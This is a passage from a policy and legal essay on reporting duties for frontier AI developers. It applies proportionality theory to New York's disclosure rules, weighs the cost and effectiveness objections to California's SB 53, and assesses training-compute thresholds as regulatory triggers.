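Many lawyers would rely mainly on proportionality to limit such duties. In *Proportionality as a Limit on Preventive Justice*, Steiker (2013) asks how far a robust proportionality requirement should reassure someone sceptical of preventive powers, and considers both the difficulty of applying it and its less obvious drawbacks. Walen describes Steiker's chapter as an assessment of proportionality as a limit on preventive detention. The burden of detention is easy to see because a person loses their freedom, whereas a reporting duty takes a few hours of a company's time and so looks proportionate to almost any aim.

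That makes proportionality a weaker limit on forms than on detention. Suppose a company's head of security spends two days a month on a safety report. Two days is little time to spend on reducing a catastrophic risk, so an official who compared any one report with that risk would approve it. But ten such reports would take 20 of the roughly 21 working days in a month, leaving the head of security about one day for other work. The official needs to compare each new report with the harm that report itself averts, and to count the time that earlier reports already take.

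Proportionality is also hard to judge because nobody knows how much harm there is to prevent. Two honest officials could apply the same test to the same reporting form and reach opposite answers.

### The careful developer who never files

A developer might test its models thoroughly, guard their weights well and never have a reportable incident, yet train a model above the threshold every year without filing a form. If its engineers are right about their models, and no official would have acted on their reports, it is not obvious that the state should penalise the company.

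Simester and von Hirsch think that people should obey a justified safety rule even when their own conduct is safe. Ferzan lists four reasons. Two also appear in Duff and Marshall's defence of the alcohol limit: a workable rule must cover some people who are safe, and people misjudge how safe they are. The other two concern what drivers owe one another: everyone benefits when others follow the rule, so opting out is selfish, and because others rely on the rule, opting out can itself be dangerous, as when one driver goes much faster than the rest expect. Duff once gave another reason, that someone who breaks such a rule shows "civic arrogance" by claiming a right to decide what their fellow citizens must leave to the law.

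Ferzan accepts that a legislature may need a broad rule, but asks why the state can't later excuse people who turn out to have been safe. Some people know they are safe, such as a driver at a red light at noon who can see for miles and sees nobody. The driver may be selfish or arrogant, but isn't on trial for those faults. Ferzan would consider punishing people whose disobedience weakens a rule that protects everyone, such as someone who drives at 100 miles an hour among other cars, but she thinks the punishment should fit that risk.

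Excusing developers who failed to comply but can prove their model was safe works badly for safety reports. To prove it, a developer would have to produce the same test results and security records that belonged in the report, but too late for a warning to help. The excuse doesn't suit registration either, because registration is meant to give officials someone to contact, and a developer can prove its model is safe without having done that.

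The careful developer's silence also makes other companies' silence harder to interpret. Suppose one of ten developers stays silent to hide a serious problem. If the other nine file, officials know which company to inspect. If five careful companies also stay silent, officials will have to inspect three or four of the six silent companies, on average, to find the right one, and the problem may get worse in the meantime.

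This makes the careful developer more like Ferzan's fast driver than her driver at the empty crossing. But its contribution to the danger is a wasted inspection and some delay, which justifies a modest civil fine and little condemnation. Even that fine is unjustified if officials never check who has failed to file.

### Six tests, applied to New York's disclosure statement

A legislator can draw six tests for a reporting duty from these arguments:

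- There is a stated route from the information to the prevention of harm.
- No lighter means would do the job about as well.
- The duty adds more value than cost to the duties already in force.
- Those who must comply have fair notice.
- The penalty fits the omission, not the catastrophe.
- Officials may use the information only for its stated purpose.

New York's disclosure statement is a good duty to try them on, because its contents are so far removed from any injury.

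Gardner requires that a law actually prevent harm, so the legislature must explain who will use each answer and how. That is easy for the statement's three points of contact, whom officials can call in an emergency. Current ownership may matter too, for instance if a hostile government controls a developer. It is much harder to explain how knowing who owned 5 per cent of a private company four years ago would help an official prevent harm. The contacts and current owners pass Gardner's test, but the ownership history needs a better explanation.

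Registration would be hard to replace with something less burdensome. The office has no other reliable way to learn whom to call at night, and asking every two years is not very intrusive. It could probably look up where some of a company's offices are, but the company can list the addresses in minutes.

Whether the statement is worth its cost depends on how much harm there is to prevent. If ten companies each spend 20 hours on it every two years, at $100 an hour, it costs them $10,000 a year in total. On the value formula's original figures, with an expected harm of $10 million a year, the statement would pay for itself if it raised the chance that official action averts the harm from 10 to 10.25 per cent. A working phone number might well do that. If the expected harm were only $100,000 a year, the statement would have to raise that chance to 35 per cent, which is not believable. The statement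 is therefore worth its cost unless catastrophe is very unlikely. This calculation leaves out the companies' shares of the office's budget, because those shares pay for administering the whole act.

Fair notice matters because, as Gardner says in summarising Husak, people can't reasonably be expected to know what a vast criminal law contains, so it tends to take them by surprise. Large frontier developers are unlikely to be surprised, because they know their own revenue, plan their compute in advance and employ lawyers. The hearing that precedes the daily penalty would also alert any that had missed the duty. The statement easily meets the requirement of fair notice, though it might not if the office added difficult questions to the form shortly before a deadline.

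The daily penalty of $1,000 is also proportionate to the omission. A company that files a month late would owe about $30,000, enough to get a manager's attention without treating the delay as a danger to anyone. The further penalty of up to $1 million that a court could add is more troubling, because the court might measure the severity of the violation by the harm the company's model could do if misused. A missing address would then be punished like a near disaster, so the statement passes only if courts consider the severity of the omission itself.

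The limit on how officials use the information addresses one of Husak's main concerns about excessive criminal law. Gardner reports that Husak particularly dislikes officials who use obscure offences to intimidate people they have singled out for other reasons. An official who wanted to pressure an AI company over its politics could find a list of its owners useful. Keeping details off the public list doesn't stop officials from misusing them. Unless another rule of state law confines the information to administering the act, the statement fails this test, though the legislature could fix that with a single clause.

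The tests would also end the series of duties in the training example fairly early. Incident reports and logs would probably pass. Quarterly certificates might pass if officials had found that many developers kept poor logs, but weekly ones would be unlikely to add enough value. A duty to report consultants would be hard to justify, because an ordinary employee would have no fair way of knowing when a colleague's advice had become reportable.

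### Do limits on criminal law apply to civil fines?

Most of the writers discussed here had crimes in mind, many of them punishable by prison. New York's penalties are civil, so a state lawyer could object that these limits belong to a different branch of law.

Husak would probably resist that objection. He defines punishment as the intentional imposition of a stigmatising deprivation, so a fine is a punishment if the state means it to stigmatise and not simply to raise revenue. He also points out that governments have an incentive to call penalties something other than punishment, because this lets them avoid the protections an accused person would have. In *Defending the Criminal Law*, Ashworth and Zedner similarly insist on the protections of criminal procedure whenever the conduct is criminal and the consequences are punitive. Their Oxford project extended the concern to civil preventive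 measures that burden people as punishment does.

Gardner doubts that severe consequences turn a civil measure into a criminal one. Taxes on alcohol, higher insurance premiums for bad drivers and damages for breach of contract all impose costs on people because of what they do, and nobody thinks of them as criminal punishments. For Tadros, the difference depends on what a court can know. A civil court uses a lower standard of proof and often doesn't ask about fault, so it can find that a company probably broke a rule but can't properly condemn it. Because it doesn't condemn defendants, it can offer them weaker protections. Ashworth adds that making defendants prove their innocence is objectionable for individuals but arguably acceptable for companies, which are not at the same disadvantage in court.

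Most of this disagreement concerns procedure. New York doesn't have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company failed to file, or show that its directors had guilty minds. But none of the six tests depends on those protections. Making the penalty civil doesn't make a pointless form useful, and Gardner says he would apply his requirement of proportionate prevention to any law, not only criminal law. The tests therefore apply to civil duties too, though a legislature can meet them with less evidence when the worst outcome is a fine the company can easily afford.

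If a legislature made employees personally liable, for example by threatening an AI company's compliance manager with prison over an unfiled report, it would need to respect the criminal law's limits in full, including the requirement of fault. *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility* (Ashworth, 2017) describes Australian laws that made executives guilty of an offence if their company broke certain regulations. After strong resistance, Australian governments drew up guidelines in 2012 under which executives should be guilty only if they could influence the company's conduct and failed to take reasonable steps.

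### Whether the chance of catastrophe loosens the limits

Simester and von Hirsch begin with a weighing exercise that gives one reason to relax the limits. The graver and more likely the harm, the stronger the case for a law against conduct that might lead to it. Ashworth likewise accepts exceptions to the presumption against punishing omissions when life is at stake and the duty is a minor interruption. A frontier model's worst possible failures would kill many people at once, and fining the developer afterwards would not undo the deaths. On this view, a legislature should accept many useless forms if one of them helps prevent such a failure.

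The opposite answer is that limits are most needed where the feared harm is catastrophic, because a large enough harm will justify any duty. Suppose an AI disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage, and daily reports would reduce its probability by one in a million each year. The reports would be worth $1 million a year. If ten developers each spent an hour a day on them at $100 an hour, they would cost $365,000 a year, so the legislature should apparently require them. But nobody can tell a reduction of one in a million from no reduction. Anyone could claim the same reduction for hourly reports, or for a duty to report consultants, so the duties could keep growing.

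Both answers are partly right, because the size of a harm matters to some of the six tests and not to others. A greater danger justifies a greater burden, so legislators can properly relax the test that weighs a duty's value against its burden. But a greater danger doesn't justify a duty if nobody can explain how it would help prevent the harm, or make a heavy duty necessary when a light one would work as well. It also doesn't make filing a form late a more serious failure. If legislators believe that AI could kill thousands of people, they have good reason to demand incident reports within hours and to hire people who can act on them, but no more reason than before to ask for the names of former shareholders.

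## The objections that reporting costs too much and that it achieves too little

Industry groups criticised California's SB 53 because they thought it would cost too much for the safety it would provide. Advocates of stricter regulation also criticised the bill, but they thought it would achieve too little because nobody would check the reports or have the power to act on them.

Legislators amended the bill heavily in the summer of 2025 to meet the industry's objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from July, covers an earlier version of the bill and the committee's own proposed amendments. By September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, much had changed:

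| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which a developer must publish a safety framework | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Developer reports every theft | Developer reports a theft only if death or injury results |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
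| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| First minor violation | No fine if the developer corrects it within 30 days | No right to correct it |

Most of these changes made the law cheaper to obey and less useful as a warning. The last one made it harsher on developers.

### The case that the duties cost too much

From January 2027, a large frontier developer will have to comply with rules in three states, which don't all set the same deadline for incident reports. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reports that companies have asked the federal government to take the lead so that they have one set of transparency rules to follow.

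A company can handle different deadlines by meeting the shortest, since a report filed within New York's 72 hours is also within California's 15 days. But its lawyers must still work out when each state's clock started and keep the filings consistent, because a discrepancy could look like a false statement. Early reports may also be incomplete. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a developer may not know all the facts after 15 days, and it will know even less after three.

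The trade groups' September letter, as the committee printed it, does not estimate the cost of compliance. The Commerce Department estimated that complying with its 2024 proposal would take each company about 333 hours a year. At $500 an hour for outside lawyers, that would cost $166,500, or 0.03 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. The state laws require more than the federal proposal did, but compliance would have to take about 30 times as many hours to cost such a company 1 per cent of its revenue.

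Compliance is partly a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. Suppose every large developer needs 20 full-time compliance staff at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is 1.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.012 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition warned legislators in July that companies disagreed about parts of the bill, and that ignoring the disagreement could give some companies a competitive advantage.

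Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already follows such practices loses little when the law requires its rivals to follow them too, but that doesn't show that Anthropic acted out of self-interest. Its stated reason was that, without a law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure.

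The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, argued in July that start-ups would spend time documenting hypothetical risks instead of dealing with real ones. This objection became much weaker when legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. It is also hard to reconcile with the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the bill neglected small developers whose models might be dangerous, because legislators can't both spare small companies and cover them fully.

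#### Secrets in a government office

In July the Chamber of Commerce's coalition said that a developer publishing its security practices in detail would be like a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. Legislators responded by asking for less detail in the published framework and by moving the assessments of internal use into confidential summaries. The coalition then objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the Office of Emergency Services.

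The worry about theft is reasonable, because a confidential file can contain more sensitive material than a public one. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2 per cent chance a year of having its risk file stolen, and a state office with equally good security holds a file on each of them. On average, the developers lose 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 files a year. The office adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 more, which doubles the expected loss, and a single break-in there exposes all ten companies. The office's files are only summaries, however, so a thief would learn less from them than from a developer's own file.

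The coalition also objected to a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. This is one of its better points, and the July version had already addressed it. A developer would have paid nothing for a first minor violation if it published the late document within 30 days of a warning. Legislators could restore that rule for frameworks and transparency reports with almost no loss of safety, but they should exclude incident reports, which are of little use a month late.

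#### Would a single federal law be cheaper?

Replacing the state laws with one federal law would remove the duplication, but its terms are hard to agree on. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In July, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan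 AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

Some critics doubt that AI developers need a law of their own. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) favors relying by default on existing laws to govern how each industry uses AI. That approach works for a model that helps a bank assess loans, because banking regulators already supervise the bank, but less well for a model still in training, which no industry is using yet.

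#### Disclosure that nobody uses

Reporting that changes nothing is wasteful even if it costs little. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. They focus mainly on laws that require a specialist to inform an ordinary person about an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment.

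For a disclosure law to work, legislators must pick the right facts and the company must present them clearly. The recipient must then read them, understand them and make a better decision. If each of these five steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, all five succeed together only 17 per cent of the time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosures pile up, leaving readers less attention for each one. They think legislators keep passing these laws anyway because disclosure looks like action, costs the government little and provokes less resistance than direct regulation.

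This argument applies well to published safety frameworks if the hope is that ordinary users will read them and choose a safer model. It applies less well to confidential incident reports, which officials have a duty to review. But officials have limited attention too, and an office with two experts could miss one alarming report among 50 routine summaries.

#### The reply on cost

Defenders of SB 53 answer that it covers very few companies and requires little of them. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. A developer can put the required information in its system card, the document in which many companies already describe a new model's tests and limitations. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages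 and intended uses.

The law also deals with several narrower complaints. It allows redactions and amended incident reports, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to see them. The 15 days for reporting an incident start only when the developer discovers it, which deals with the trade groups' worry that developers would have to report incidents involving models that other companies had modified.

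These are good answers to the objection about cost, but they don't answer Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who could point out that a law is unlikely to improve safety much if it mainly requires what companies already do. Anthropic would reply that the law stops companies from abandoning those practices later, which is a real benefit only if somebody would notice when they did.

### The case that the duties achieve too little

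In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called the law a good first step towards transparency but objected mainly that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. It expected the state to act only in fairly egregious cases, because officials would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

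The group also objected that a developer can promise almost nothing in its framework. A developer could write that it does very little about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and SB 53 would allow this. A developer that makes a serious promise can withdraw it by publishing a new version of the framework. Legislators had a reason to permit changes, since trade groups feared that developers would be stuck with outdated safety techniques they had published, but developers can also use this freedom to adopt worse techniques.

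SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a risk, even one the developer has identified in a model already in use. If the developer hasn't committed to a response in its framework, it can describe the danger accurately, leave the model running and still comply with the law.

#### What an audit would add

The audit that legislators removed from SB 53 would have closed part of this gap. An independent auditor would have examined whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have listed any passages too vague to show whether the developer had complied. This matters because no one could show that a company had broken a promise to test its models "as appropriate". The attorney general would have received a summary within 30 days after the audit was completed.

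Audits in Illinois mainly test a developer against its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would add a separate judgement about whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises to test for biological weapons risks once a year, and does so, would comply with its framework, but the framework would be judged inadequate if the developer's models improved so fast that annual tests missed several generations of them. Under the blueprint, the government would always make the judgement about adequacy, and it would set minimum standards that it could raise over time.

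Under the blueprint, government examiners would do all the checking at first, because the group thinks no healthy market for independent auditors exists yet. California's legislators had the same concern when they delayed their audit until 2030. If private auditors later joined in, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. No auditor could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer, because it might otherwise go easy on its largest customer.

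#### Why critics want a power to block

Audits deter developers only if the consequences of failing one are serious. Suppose a promised set of tests would cost $5 million and delay a release by a month, losing $100 million in sales. A developer that skips the tests gains $105 million. Even if an auditor were certain to find out, the developer would face a fine of at most $1 million in California. It might fear for its reputation, but the fine alone would hardly affect its decision. If officials could block the release until the tests were complete, skipping them would no longer save any time.

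The blueprint includes such a power for emergencies. Senior federal officials could order a developer to halt training, stop using a model internally or withdraw it from service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In the earlier value calculation, a power to halt models made a reporting duty four times as valuable.

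Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and for strong state laws to be kept. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group had already complained that the Great American AI Act did too little about advanced AI. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, citing its standards, its provisions for checking compliance and its effect on state laws.

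#### Reporting how AI builds AI

Some of these critics also want developers to report more. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group's August blueprint sets out such a duty in detail.

Under the blueprint, each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. These rules are modeled on American securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events promptly. The filings would rely on figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people review.

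An invented example shows what officials could learn. In one quarter, AI systems make 200,000 unsupervised changes to a developer's research code, and staff check 2,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Two quarters later, the systems make 2 million changes and staff still check 2,000, so the share checked has fallen by nine-tenths, to 0.1 per cent. Officials would not learn of this drop from the incident reports that the state laws require, because no incident has occurred.

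The group gives three reasons for singling out automated AI research. First, it could speed up every other danger until standards can't keep up. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the rules need to come early. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress or stall, and most of the evidence stays inside companies. Some of this concern is shared within the industry. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for the government to build the capacity to "pace" such research.

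Lorica asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or lets an agent run experiments and choose the best results. An unclear boundary is a serious defect in a ban, because a company can't tell what it may do. Uncertainty is less of a problem for a reporting duty, since a company that is unsure can describe the activity and let officials classify it. But if two companies count autonomous work differently, officials can't compare their figures. The blueprint leaves the measurement rules to a regulator, so whether the figures are comparable depends largely on how well the regulator writes those rules.

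This duty would also revive the industry's fears of exposing secrets, because a company's research methods are among its most valuable knowledge. The blueprint would keep the filings confidential and require public summaries only of safety, evaluation and oversight. It would also protect developers from punishment merely for reporting the truth, so they would have less reason to hide bad figures.

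#### The reply that reporting has to come first

Officials can't use stronger powers well without information, much of which only the companies have. A court asked to extend an emergency order would want evidence of imminent harm. A regulator setting a minimum standard for tests would need to know which tests developers already run and which work. An official who blocked models without this knowledge would probably block some safe ones and allow some dangerous ones.

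This reply is a good reason to begin with reporting, which Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't dispute, but a weak reason to stop there. Officials can't learn from developers' own reports what the developers left out, so an authority that relies on them may never learn that it needs more power. Waiting is also risky because, if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs would be 25 times as large after two years of gathering reports. Starting California's audits in 2030 was one way to put reporting first and verification later, but legislators removed the audits.

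### Where the views part

Both sides' arguments depend on whether training compute identifies the right developers. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted SB 53 to focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on the model, the software around it and computing power together. The group's blueprint would start with developers that have passed 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year, then move to a definition based on capabilities when one is workable. If developers below the threshold can produce dangerous models, covering only a few developers keeps costs down but also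 makes the reporting duties less effective.

Critics of the cost and advocates of stronger powers also disagree about whether reports change what anyone does. If an official averted even one serious harm by reading a report, that could justify many years of filing. Such cases are hard to identify because nobody can observe what would have happened without the report. It is easier to find out whether developers fix problems before they have to disclose them, and whether officials ever follow up on the reports they receive.

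The value of an audit depends on how often unaudited reports are false or incomplete. Audits mostly add expense if developers nearly always tell the truth, but if they often don't, an unaudited report may be worse than none, because an official who believes it will look elsewhere for danger. An unaudited system produces little evidence of how often developers misreport, so legislators have to rely on evidence from other industries, whistleblowers and the few cases in which outsiders have checked a developer's account.

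The remaining dispute is over whether the duties can be kept limited. The August blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each part beforehand. A sceptic could reply that Congress might renew it out of habit, and that New York's office can already add reporting duties without weighing their cost. Recent history supports both sides. California's legislators cut SB 53 back within two months when industry objected, but Illinois enacted a similar law that restored the audit within a year of SB 53's passage.

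## Whether training compute is a sound trigger

A compute threshold puts a duty on the right developers only if they can calculate their compute and if compute is a reasonable guide to danger. Developers can calculate it fairly well, but it has always been a rough guide to danger, and several findings from 2026 suggest that it is getting less reliable.

### Estimating the compute of a published model

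Of the six operations per weight and token in the Commission's formula, two come from processing the token, when the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a sum. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

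*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared this figure with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. By either figure, the model is well above the European threshold and well below the one in California and New York. As another check, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would need about 67 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed to do that many operations, which is a normal length for a large run.

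Estimates of training compute based on the chips and on the model don't always agree closely. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, more than the 30 per cent margin in the Commission's guidelines. They suggest that developers report both and that officials use the geometric mean, which would typically lie within about 18 per cent of each. An error of that size matters only to a company close to the threshold.

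Deciding what to count can matter far more. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and learns from the attempts that go well. Producing the attempts may take much more computing than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself Go, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a developer that left out the practice would shrink its total more than 500-fold. Erben and colleagues would count the practice, because its value depended on the state of the model being trained. They would leave out artificial text that any developer could reuse, although the AI Act counts it. The state laws count reinforcement learning, a term that most naturally includes the practice attempts.

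These choices used to affect only a small part of the total. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that one stage of Llama 3.1's fine-tuning took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training.

### Compute as a guide to danger

The first argument for using compute as a trigger is that nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that compute is objective and that others can verify it after training. Developers are also unlikely to misjudge their compute by a factor of ten, because they have to buy or rent the chips. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the owner of a data centre may be able to check how much compute a customer uses, whereas outsiders often can't observe the size of the customer's training data. Outside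 checks matter because companies may not be candid about whether a law applies to them. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide that for themselves, and many did nothing.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published a well-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds leave out what happens when people use a model. A developer can also arrange its training to stay under a threshold.

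Bommasani and colleagues make some of the same criticisms. Training compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it, so it is the same for a model that never leaves the laboratory as for an identical one that millions of people download. Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, it found no image generators, even though some were excellent at producing images.

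Later evidence supports the critics on several points. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put its effort into further training of a smaller model. Ranking the two by compute would therefore put the older model first.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares another pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The legal thresholds count reinforcement learning, which weakens this example as evidence against them. But it does show that total compute is a poor guide to capability if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds much more capability than one used for pre-training.

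A threshold on training compute cannot account for the compute used when a model is run. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of five. If a user lets it make ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success rises from 20 to 89 per cent, while the training compute stays the same. Ansari also notes that developers can make a modest model much more capable by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory.

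Critics and defenders of a compute trigger differ less in their policy recommendations than in their arguments. Ansari, like Bommasani and colleagues, accepts compute as a first filter but not as the only test.

### How fast a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so more capable models gradually fit under a fixed threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take

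10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

in 2028. It would escape the state laws easily and be only just above the European threshold.

Threefold a year is a reasonable assumption, but the best recent estimate is slightly lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined four estimates and found that the compute needed falls about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate, about 3.2-fold, is for the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. The other three are for training and lowered the average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models of similar ability and found a median of about tenfold, but its results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it warns that the method is "quite unreliable".

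| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed ability | What takes 10^26 operations in 2026 takes, in 2028 | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 7.5-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 1 year |

On the central estimate, the compute needed to match a model trained at the state thresholds falls tenfold in two and a half years. A legislator who planned on that estimate would have less than half that time if the 7.5-fold rate proved correct.

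A yearly average may also misrepresent these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but finds that the gain for very small models might be only 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress depends on a few such changes, a threshold may work for years and then become outdated in months.

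By 2026, training may have become efficient enough for very capable models to fall below the compute thresholds. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, with far fewer chips than the largest developers, matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro using about a fiftieth of the operations. The run cost around $500,000 and used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, half the compute of GPT-3. Magic then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and beat every open pre-trained model at predicting text. That run used about a sixth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and about a sixtieth of that needed to reach the American ones. The comparison leaves out closed models and doesn't measure dangerous abilities. But defenders of compute thresholds consider it an advantage that they spare small companies, and this becomes a weakness if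 those companies can train very capable models.

OpenAI's figures also suggest faster progress. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, so the acceleration alone doesn't give a new rate for the table. If much of the acceleration came from efficiency, the table's rates are probably too low.

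Even with a precise rate, officials couldn't know which way to move a threshold until they decided what it should cover. To keep covering the abilities it covered in 2026, they would have to lower it from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^25 by 2028, on the central estimate. To cover only the largest runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, they would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of about 160. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They add that an ability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself. That can justify dropping some older models, but age alone doesn't make an ability to help make a biological weapon safe.

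### How many models the thresholds cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The brackets in the table give their 90 per cent intervals.

| Threshold and date | Forecast by Kumar and Manning | Count by Epoch AI |
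|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 24 |
| 10^25, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 33 by mid-2025 |
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | – |
| 10^26, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 2 by mid-2025 |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | – |
| 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |

The counts so far fit the forecasts, but they test only the first part of the forecast period. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. Its main forecast is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the two are not independent because both rely on Epoch AI's database.

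The counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI rated its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. For many of the rest, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known figures. It also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but might not be. A developer may be able to measure compute objectively from its own records, but an outsider often has to guess. An authority that received advance notice of training runs could keep an accurate count.

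The Commission must handle a notice for each model, so more models mean more work. On the median forecast, 32 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If an official spent 20 working days on each notice, the 2028 models would occupy about four or five people, which is manageable. Testing all 48 models thoroughly would be much harder to staff. New York's register grows more slowly because it lists developers, each of which may have many models.

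A threshold could also move with the largest run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would suit an authority with a fixed staff. But developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so a company might not know where the threshold was. An authority that received notices could solve this by publishing the current figure every six months.

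### Other triggers

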